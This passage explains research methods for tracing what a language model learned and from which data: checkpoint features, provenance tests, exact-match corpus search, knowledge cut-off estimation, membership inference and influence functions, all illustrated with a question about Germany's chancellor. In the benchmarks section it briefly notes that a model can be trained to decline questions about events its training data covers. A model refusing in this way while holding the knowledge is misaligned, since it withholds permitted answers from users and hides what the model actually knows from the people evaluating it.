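Researchers can look for changes inside the model before those changes affect its answers. One tool is a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They treated features from neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 positions in a text correlated at 0.5 or higher. They counted a feature as born if it had no match in the earlier checkpoint, and as dead if it had no match in the later one. Births per step fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training.

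Some of those births and deaths may be artefacts, because two autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features even from the same model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives this as the reason for fitting a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, to all checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did so for sets of three checkpoints and measured how much each feature mattered for grammar at each one. They estimated the effect of switching a feature off on the model's preference for the correct next word. If IE_c is that effect at checkpoint c, the feature's relative importance there is

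RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2| + |IE_3|)

For a feature in Pythia 1B that responds to "man", the values were 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have made the feature's role look stable. In OLMo 1B, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion.

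In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around one point in training, while more complex features form later. Other researchers track circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a task. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) reports that during continued pretraining, the share of attention components that help recall facts rises from almost zero and then levels off.

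This work can show that a model is developing the ability to recall facts, or that it now produces the same answer in a different way. It is less useful for a single fact. The features that Bayazit and colleagues describe concern grammar and word types, so a feature for a fact as specific as Merz needing two ballots is unlikely. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) also warns that crosscoder features only approximate what the network has learned. For the chancellor question, the log-probability of the right sentence is a simpler and probably better measure.

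### Is the checkpoint from the right training run?

Bracketing assumes that the surviving checkpoints and the original model come from the same training run. File names and documentation may be wrong, so a test that depends only on the models' behaviour is useful. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides one based on the fading described above. Models give slightly higher probabilities to text they saw late in training than to text they saw early, and this trace of the training order persists in models derived from them.

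The tester needs a sample of the training texts x_i, with the step t_i at which the known run used each one. The suspected descendant gives each text a probability μ(x_i), and the statistic is

φ = ρ({log μ(x_i)}, {t_i})

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the texts by probability with their order in training. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect has nothing to do with the run, φ should differ from zero only by chance. Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model. Replacing log μ(x_i) with log(μ(x_i)/μ₀(x_i)), where μ₀ is an unrelated reference model, removes much of this noise and cuts the number of queries about tenfold.

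The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, so the test needs many texts. A correlation of φ across n texts is roughly φ√n standard errors from zero. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 texts is one standard error from zero, which could easily happen by chance, but the same correlation across a million texts is ten standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance about once in 10²³ tries.

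The p-value (the probability of getting a result this strong by chance) was at most about 10⁻⁸ for all but six of 41 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models. The weakest results came from small Pythia models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. OLMo 7B still showed a trace of the order of its first pass through the data after training on another 544 billion tokens.

The test also turned up an error in the open Pythia suite. Many researchers use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study training, but it was almost certainly trained on the version of the data with duplicates, contrary to its name and documentation.

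A positive result means that the suspect model depends on the training run, but it does not identify the checkpoint the suspect descends from or what happened afterwards. Two chatbots fine-tuned from the same base model would both test positive. In principle, an investigator could narrow down the checkpoint by running the test on successive stretches of the training data, because a model that branched off at step 45,000 should show no trace of the data order after that point. A negative result may only mean that the investigator made too few queries or that the suspect was badly degraded. The guarantee against false positives also depends on the training data being shuffled. If a developer feeds in news by date, an unrelated model that is more familiar with recent events could also show a correlation.

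The larger obstacle is that nobody can query an original model that wasn't kept. If only its outputs survive, one version of the test counts the eight-token phrases they share with each batch of training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, the signal became consistent only with several hundred thousand tokens of output or more. Another version retrains the last part of the run on reshuffled data and checks whether the text is more likely under the real order. With very small models, 320 tokens were enough, but the retraining takes a lot of compute for large ones. The two words "Olaf Scholz" are far too little text for either version, though a company's archive of chatbot conversations could be enough.

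### From the checkpoint to the model people used

Even a checkpoint from the right training run may be a poor substitute for the model that produced the output. Developers often don't release copies from the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning stages, so the investigator has only a base model and a later release. The experiments with Qwen3 show that a short series of small updates can leave a model unable to recall a fact, so even if the base model can recall Merz's election, the chatbot may not have been able to mention it. The provider may also have served a copy with rounded weights, or added instructions that no checkpoint contains.

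Sometimes the saved weights aren't the ones that produced the recorded data. *Checkpoint Reload Explains Most of the Measured State Gap* (2026) describes a training program for a small model that stores data computed with the last weights, then reloads the checkpoint with the best test score and normally discards the last weights.

Training runs also fork and merge. Anthropic, for example, trained two continuations of Mythos 5 from one midway checkpoint, and a checkpoint from one branch is not a later state of the other. Developers can merge models by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned versions. The averaged model doesn't belong anywhere on the timeline because it never existed at any step of any run, so the investigator has to test it directly. The lineage test doesn't reveal the problem, because averaged models still carry the trace of their common ancestor.

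A model's knowledge may not change steadily between saved checkpoints. If the checkpoints at steps 40,000 and 50,000 both pass a test, a checkpoint at 45,000 probably would have too, but a collapse and recovery like the one Palit and colleagues describe could have happened in between. If both fail, the model may still have seen the fact once between those steps and briefly been able to repeat it.

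The data, code and random seed are sometimes enough to recreate the missing weights. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), the researchers retrain small networks from the seed, save checkpoints at the steps they want and compare hashes with those from the first run, stopping if any do not match.

A rerun can also show how much the data in the interval mattered. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, repeated stretches of Pythia's training without some of the examples that seemed to promote induction heads, components that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token. The heads still formed, but later. For a commercial model, such a rerun would need the developer's help and a lot of computing time, and differences in rounding could keep the recreated weights from matching the lost ones exactly.

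## Searching the training data

If neither the original model nor a nearby checkpoint survives, the training data can still show what the model could have learned. A single report of Merz's election in the data would not show that the model knew of it, because training on a text once changes a model very little.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how little training on a document once changes a model's predictions. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one of each pair, chosen at random, into the training data of OLMo 2 1B. They then repeated an official 50-billion-token stage of its training and compared the result with the Allen Institute's own model, which had been trained on the same data without the insertions. Training on a document once raised its log-probability by an average of 0.0221 per token,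 beyond any change in its partner. Since e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022, an average token became about 2% more likely, which would take a probability of 10% to 10.2%. A surprising name such as "Merz" might gain more, but one report would rarely change the model's answer from "Scholz" to "Merz". Repetition had a much larger effect, making the average token of a scientific paper about twice as likely after the model had trained on the paper 32 times.

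### Finding exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. For the largest OLMo 2 chat model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, covering every stage of training. In tests on responses averaging 458 tokens, the search took about 4.5 seconds.

Reading the whole corpus for every search would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. This lists every position in the corpus, sorted in dictionary order by the text that starts there, so that passages with the same opening words sit next to each other. To look up a phrase, the program checks whether it belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the remaining half. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions down to one takes about 42 such steps. The tool then works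 as follows:

1. *Find the longest matches.* The program looks up the text of the response from each position onwards. If the corpus doesn't contain all of it, the passage with the longest matching opening must be next to the place where the text would belong in the list, so one lookup per position is enough. The program drops any match that lies inside a longer one, and it doesn't let matches cut words in half or run on past the end of a sentence.
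2. *Keep the unusual ones.* It multiplies together how common each token of a match is in the corpus and keeps the matches with the lowest products. This favours long passages and rare words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the response, or 23 for a response of 458 tokens.
3. *Fetch documents.* It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, picking at random if there are more.
4. *Merge.* It joins overlapping matches, and excerpts from the same document.
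5. *Rank.* It sorts the documents by BM25, a standard score for keyword searches that rewards words shared with the prompt and response, especially rare ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) applies this search to a short biography of the singer Celine Dion. One match ends with "when she won the 1988" and the next begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". A document containing the whole sentence would have produced one longer match, so the model didn't copy the sentence from a single source. It could still have learned the fact from pages that worded it differently.

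Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool finds as causes of the output. For the answer "Olaf Scholz", for example, the tool would return ten random documents out of the vast number that contain the name, and removing those ten from the training data would almost certainly not change the answer. Estimating causes requires methods that use the model as well as the data, such as influence functions.

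For the chancellor question, searching for the fact is more useful than searching for the output. An investigator could search for "Chancellor Friedrich Merz" and "Bundeskanzler Merz", then read the hits, since some may be forecasts from before the vote. Finding no report of the election in either language would be strong evidence that the model was never trained on one.

### Why a stated cut-off date misleads

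Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they often rely on the developer's stated knowledge cut-off date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed that this date can be years away from the date of the text a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's average perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, and it is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the effective cut-off.

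The training data of RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best fitted the versions from mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the training data came from before 2023. New crawls of the web contain many old pages, and the developers' software for removing duplicates had missed near-identical copies. Similarly, a crawl from late May 2025 used to train a model could contain many more copies of a page naming Scholz as chancellor than of its updated version.

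Cheng and colleagues' method is a poor guide to when the data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found that it missed the true end of the pretraining data by an average of 2.71 years across 13 base models, partly because it was designed to find the best-fitting version, not the latest one. Van Adrichem and colleagues instead gave the models openings such as "In 2021 there" and looked for the first year in which a present or future verb was more likely than "was" or "were". This estimate was off by about 10 months on average. Asking a chat model what year it is works less well, because an instruction naming another year changed the answer in 94.6% of cases.

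Questions about dated events are closer to what an investigator needs. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for sudden drops in the scores. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 200 multiple-choice questions on financial news for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fitted a line to the monthly scores that stays high, slopes down and then stays low, and took the first low month as the boundary.

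| Model | Cut-off stated by the developer | Measured drop or boundary | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
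| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model's scores may reflect separate stages of training. This seems doubtful for the February 2023 drop, because 12 other models from eight other companies show a drop in the same month. A change in the questions or in the text available on the web would be a simpler explanation. Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, since a developer can train a model to decline questions about events covered in its training data.

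The two GPT models' answers appear to reflect events after their stated cut-off dates, but the evidence is modest. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on random samples of the questions, the boundary for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from March to June, and March would fit the stated date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 did not identify a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year, but gave the correct date, 15 November, when the prompt put its cut-off in November. The answer may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a November visit. Paleka and colleagues recommend allowing a margin of a few months after the stated date, and treat the release date as the only firm limit on what the weights can contain.

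Anthropic states that Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge ends in February 2025 and its training data in July 2025. Merz's election falls between those dates, so the training data probably included reports of it. But the model's accuracy on the financial questions had already fallen from 37.0% for January to 27.2% for February, close to the 25% expected from guessing. One likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for years, and a crawl soon afterwards collects only the first reports. If the model answered "Olaf Scholz", the mistake would be unsurprising given the February date, but it would not show that reports of Merz's election were missing from the training data.

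A single date also hides differences between subjects. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industry news and August for economic and political news.

### Was this text in the training data?

Membership inference tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Any good model finds a cliché likely, so the likelihood-ratio test asks how much better the result fits a model that has read the text than one that hasn't:

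Λ = p(ℓ | model trained on the text) / p(ℓ | model not trained on it)

Here ℓ is the text's cross-entropy under the model being investigated. To estimate the two probabilities, researchers train many reference models on random halves of a dataset, so that about half of them are trained on any given text. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this is the most powerful test possible. Researchers usually assume that ℓ follows a bell curve, and the guarantee fails if it doesn't.

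Suppose models that have read a text give it a cross-entropy of 2.48 on average, the others give it 2.50, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.03. If the model under investigation gives it 2.47, then

Λ = exp(−0.01² / (2 × 0.03²)) / exp(−0.03² / (2 × 0.03²)) ≈ 0.946 / 0.607 ≈ 1.6

The result is only 1.6 times as likely if the model has read the text as if it hasn't, which is weak evidence. These numbers are invented, but the small gap and wide spread are typical. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to run this test properly. AUC never reached 0.7 (0.5 is chance) for models trained with one pass over their data, as is common in large training runs. For one small model, two passes over half the data raised AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

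Banaei and colleagues had an even better comparison, a model that differed only in the inserted documents. Their test had an AUC of 0.767. But when they set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of documents that were not in the training data, it flagged only 3.8% of those that appeared there once. At that threshold, if one candidate document in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms.

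The test works much better on a collection. The difference within a pair averaged 0.0221, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. Over 13 pairs, the average is therefore

0.0221 / (0.0309 / √13) ≈ 2.6

standard errors above zero, enough to detect the training about 80% of the time at the usual 5% level. With only the checkpoint from before this training stage for comparison, the test needs 87 pairs. A newspaper could thus find out whether a model had trained on its archive more easily than whether the model had read its report of 6 May.

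The comparison texts must closely resemble the texts being tested, however. Training on some scientific papers also made papers outside the training data more likely, by 0.0421 per token, which was more than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers the model had not trained on with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

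Many published tests have a similar flaw: the texts the model was trained on and the texts it wasn't come from different periods. One popular test set uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 for the first group and pages from after 2023 for the second. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a program that never sees the model can separate such groups by judging when each text was written. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports AUCs of 0.71–0.86 for such a program on four types of text, which is better than many real tests achieve. Hayes and colleagues therefore don't accept the results near 0.8 that others obtained by splitting texts at a cut-off date.

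*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing texts used in training before a certain checkpoint with texts used only after it. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matches texts that were used in training with texts that were not, by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date. The best of 18 methods had an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts shifted AUCs by up to 0.42. For the chancellor question, the obvious comparison for reports from May 2025 is reports from a later month, but these would be mismatched by date. Unpublished drafts from the same week would be better, though they would also differ from the published articles, which have been edited.

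### What a search can miss

Even with full access to the data, an exact search misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on 7-token snippets but much worse on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match. Membership tests have a related weakness. When Banaei and colleagues inserted papers in one file format and tested the model on text extracted from another, they found only about 35% of the effect.

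Near-copies also make it less clear what it means for a text to be in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text outside the training data may overlap heavily with texts inside it. If hundreds of websites carried the same agency report on Merz's election, it hardly matters whether one newspaper's copy was among the training documents, because the model could have learned the fact from any of the others, and probably learned it from many of them together.

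Sometimes no single document contains the fact. One article might report that the Christian Democrats' leader had become chancellor on the second ballot, without naming him, and another that Merz led the party. A model could combine the two, but a search for "Merz" near "second ballot" would find nothing. Investigators should therefore also search for separate facts that a model could combine to work out the answer.

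Text written by other models can end a search too early. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data includes examples from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. If one of these supplied a fact, the search would stop at ChatGPT's reply because the data behind that reply is private. Dates on such text can also be misleading. An older model asked in June 2025 to write practice questions about German politics could easily produce "Who is the chancellor? Olaf Scholz", and the developer's records would date this outdated answer after Merz's election.

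## Influence functions

A search can find every document that names Scholz as chancellor, but it can't show which of them made the model answer "Olaf Scholz". Counterfactual retraining tests this directly by removing a document, training the model again from the start and comparing the answers. For a large model, each document tested would require as much computation as the original training. Influence functions instead estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians invented them in the 1970s to measure how much one data point affects a fit, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

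### The formula

Training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Here z₁ to z_N are the training documents, and the loss L of a document is the negative of its log-probability. Suppose training has found the best weights, θ*. Now give one document z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The best weights shift to a new point, θ*(ε). At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so

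∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list with one slope for each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H · dθ*/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of J, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. Let f(θ) be the quantity under investigation, such as the log-probability of "Olaf Scholz" after the June 2025 question. By the chain rule, the influence of document z on f is

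I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ*) points in the direction that makes the document less likely, and the minus sign reverses it to give the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a movement, which is smaller in directions where J curves steeply, because the rest of the training data holds the weights in place there, and larger where J is nearly flat. ∇f then converts the movement into a change in the answer's log-probability.

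A positive score means the document supports the answer. Removing the document corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N. Some papers replace f with the answer's loss and leave out the minus sign. The two changes cancel, so a positive score still means support.

### An example with one parameter

Suppose the model is a single number θ, the training values are 1, 1 and 4, and the loss for a value x is (x − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 2. To find the influence of the 4 on θ, set f(θ) = θ, so ∇f = 1. The gradient of the loss for the 4 is 2(2 − 4) = −4. The second derivative of every loss is 2, so H = 2.

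I(4) = −1 × (1/2) × (−4) = 2

With the 4 removed, the formula predicts a new value of 2 − 2/3 ≈ 1.33, while refitting to the two remaining values gives 1.

The prediction has the right direction but only two-thirds of the right size, because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact best fit is θ*(ε) = (2 + 4ε)/(1 + ε), and the formula uses the tangent to this curve at ε = 0. For a model that only fits a mean, the predicted change is always (N − 1)/N of the true change. With a million values, the prediction would be too small by one part in a million, so the approximation is a minor problem when the training set is large and only one document is removed.

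### Why the assumptions fail in neural networks

The derivation assumes that there is one best set of weights, that training has reached it, and that H has an inverse. Large neural networks usually meet none of these conditions.

Suppose a model's output depends only on the sum of two weights, a + b. Raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the output and the loss unchanged. The curvature is therefore zero in that direction, and inverting H would mean dividing by zero. Developers also tend to stop training while the loss is still falling, to save money or to keep the model from fitting the training data too closely. The curvature can then be negative in some directions, because the weights are not at a minimum.

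The usual fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton approximation to the Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and never has negative curvature. The damping term λI adds a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, so G + λI always has an inverse.

This changes the question that the formula answers. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two are ordinary errors, from using a straight line and from inverting the matrix inexactly. The other three come from the broken assumptions:

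- Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different solution, whereas the formula starts from the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the weights close to where they were.
- Retraining an unfinished model to completion changes it for reasons that have nothing to do with the missing document.

In the neural networks they tested, these three differences were much larger than the two errors. The damped formula turned out to be a good approximation to something else, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of weights that minimises

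(average change in predictions on the training data) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) |θ − θˢ|²

where θˢ are the weights at which training stopped. The first term (a Bregman divergence) is zero if the predictions stay as they were. With a negative ε, this describes making the trained model unlearn one document while disturbing its other predictions and its weights as little as possible.

In the one-parameter example, damping with λ = 2 doubles the curvature, so the formula now predicts that removing the 4 gives 1.67. The exact solution to the damped problem is 1.6, and refitting without the 4 still gives 1.

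Bae and colleagues trained five classifiers on images of handwritten digits and, for each, tested the effect of removing 20 random training images, one at a time. The formula's predictions had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, and 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response function. The sample and the networks were small, but the difference between the two sets of correlations is large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

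For the June 2025 answer, the damped formula estimates how much less likely "Olaf Scholz" would become if the original model unlearned one article. It doesn't estimate how a model that had never seen the article would have answered, which is closer to what people usually mean by the origin of an answer. Unrolling methods, which retrace the steps of training, are designed to estimate that instead.

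### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Older methods avoid constructing this matrix by approximating the product of its inverse and a gradient. The approximation often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a shortcut called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works as follows:

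1. Treat each layer separately and ignore any curvature that links one layer to another.
2. Within a layer, the gradient for each weight is an input to the layer multiplied by a gradient at one of its outputs. Assume that these two are independent. The layer's curvature is then roughly A ⊗ S, where A records how the inputs vary together and S does the same for the output gradients. The symbol ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S.
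3. Find the eigenvectors of A and S, the directions along which each varies independently. Together they give a set of directions for the whole layer.
4. Measure the average squared gradient along each of these directions and use it as the curvature there, in place of the value that A ⊗ S implies. This is the eigenvalue correction.
5. Add λ to each value and divide.

A layer with 4,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 64 million weights, so its full curvature table would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ entries. A and S together have 272 million entries, and the correction adds 64 million numbers.

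Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights and found it about as accurate as the older iterative method and far faster. For simplicity, they left out the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and analysed only the layers that process each token separately. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured the effect of this omission on a very small model, where the accuracy score fell from 0.612 to 0.523.

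The remaining difficulty is computing the gradient of every training document, which takes as much compute as pretraining and, without further tricks, must be repeated for each new query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this computation. One was to use a keyword search to pick 10,000 candidate passages per query, which misses influential text that shares few words with the query. The other was to compute each gradient once and use it for dozens of queries before discarding it. Even so, they could search only part of the pretraining data.

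Storing the gradients would let investigators reuse them for future queries, but a single gradient for an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 gigabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, compress the gradients. They keep the directions in which EK-FAC finds the most curvature, narrow these to the ones along which the training gradients vary most, and store only the sign of each remaining number, plus one overall size for each part of the network. For a version of OLMo 2 with 32 billion weights, this method cut the storage from 62.4 gigabytes to about 116 kilobytes per example. Each example took about a quarter of a second on one processor, so a million would take just under three days.

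Researchers often check such methods with the linear datamodeling score. They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and predict each result by adding up the scores of the documents in that subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual results, so 1 means that the method ranked all the subsets correctly. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Heo and colleagues scored higher with 96 kilobytes per example than rival compression methods did with 16 times as much. Retraining the larger models would have taken too much computation, so for those they checked only whether their rankings agreed with those of EK-FAC, which can't reveal EK-FAC's own mistakes.

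TrackStar goes further in simplifying the formula and has covered an entire pretraining corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, score a document z for a query q by the cosine of the angle between two processed gradients:

score(z, q) = cos(g(z), g(q)), where g = R^(−1/2) P (∇L / √V)

V is the typical squared size of each gradient component, which the training algorithm has already estimated. Dividing by its square root stops a few very large components from dominating. P is a random projection that reduces billions of numbers to 65,536 while roughly preserving angles. R roughly approximates the curvature, adjusted to give less weight to components that all the test questions share, such as those from their common sentence template. Long documents tend to have large gradients, and using the cosine removes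 this advantage. It also means the score ranks documents but no longer predicts the size of any change. The researchers applied TrackStar to a model with 8 billion weights and all 365 million passages in its training data, about 160 billion tokens. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

### Do high scores find the right data?

Most tests of these methods on language models have assumed that researchers can recognise influential text when they see it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, set up a stricter test. They trained one model with all the training sentences that had a certain property and another with those sentences removed, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked whether influence scores for those questions identified the removed sentences.

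The models were GPT-2-style networks trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, the researchers removed sentences with a particular construction, such as words that normally need a negation ("anymore" in "I'm not playing anymore"). Removing these sentences cut the largest model's accuracy from 86% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. For facts, they removed sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was rare enough.

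With the best method for each construction, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the removed property for "there are few cars". The share was about half for the negation words and for question word order, and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, it was at most 35% for a model trained on a general collection of texts and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction did best on grammar, and TrackStar did best on facts.

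BM25, the standard keyword score, found the reflexives perfectly, matched the best influence method on question word order, and did worse on the rest. It did poorly on facts partly because the test ranked sentences by how much better they matched the right answer than a wrong one, which for a keyword search mostly rewards sentences containing the answer's name. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the right answer alone.

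The factual results also rest on few examples. Removing the evidence lowered accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points on facts with enough support in the data, which left 52 facts to test for the general model and 261 for the Wikipedia model. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of those facts may have been included by chance.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores by removing the high-scoring data. For each of 15 points of English grammar, they set aside sentences that directly showed the construction and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then retrained from the same starting weights with the same data order, and compared the result with that of removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. In all, they trained 270 models with different data removed.

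Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every point of grammar and all five sets of starting weights. The difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25. The loss was specific to each point of grammar, since removing the sentences that mattered for one lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points.

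This is good evidence that the scores can identify groups of training sentences that matter, but it doesn't validate the score of any single sentence or the predicted size of an effect. The models had only 67 million weights, and the largest losses were mostly on grammar they had barely learned in the first place.

### Facts and keyword search

Keyword search is a strong competitor to influence functions for tracing facts. For each of about 5,400 facts, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues searched the whole training corpus of their 8-billion-parameter model, comparing TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search method, and Gecko, which matches texts by meaning. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed.

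| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages did more to make the model likely to give the answer. In a smaller search of Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

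The second column probably overstates how well TrackStar works, because an extra training step moves the weights along the passage's gradient at the final checkpoint, and TrackStar ranks passages by those same gradients. The step also measures how a passage would affect the finished model, which may differ from how it affected the model during training.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, argue that earlier comparisons favoured keyword search because the supporting text shared so many words with the question. To reduce that overlap, they replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. On Llama 3.1 8B, the keyword method BM25 then put 31.3% of the relevant documents in its top 50, while comparing gradients by cosine similarity found 62.6%. Comparing the model's activations for the two texts found 62.5%, so the gradients may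 not have been worth computing. EK-FAC beat BM25 on a model with a billion weights (48.5% against 23.6%), but Jiao and colleagues could not scale their version to the larger model.

No method came first on every task in the benchmark. In the task of finding a few unsafe conversations among thousands of harmless ones, EK-FAC scored 0.609 out of 1 on Llama 3.2 1B. After the researchers added safe refusals written in a similar style, its score fell to 0.334. An investigator could have the same trouble with the chancellor question, because a forecast that Merz will win and a report that he has won may look much alike.

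### Influential data need not state the fact

Researchers who defend influence functions argue that keyword search and influence scores measure different things. A model can learn to give an answer from text that never states it, and an influence score should pick up that text too.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues give the example of a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema. The top passage said only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. For a question about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science. The first name may have been enough for the model to guess the correct answer, Addis Ababa. Sindlinger and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Of the ten most influential sentences for each fact in their Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one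 half of the fact and 19% mentioned both. The results of Dai and colleagues are the best support for the defence, because removing sentences that did not show the construction directly still made the models perform worse.

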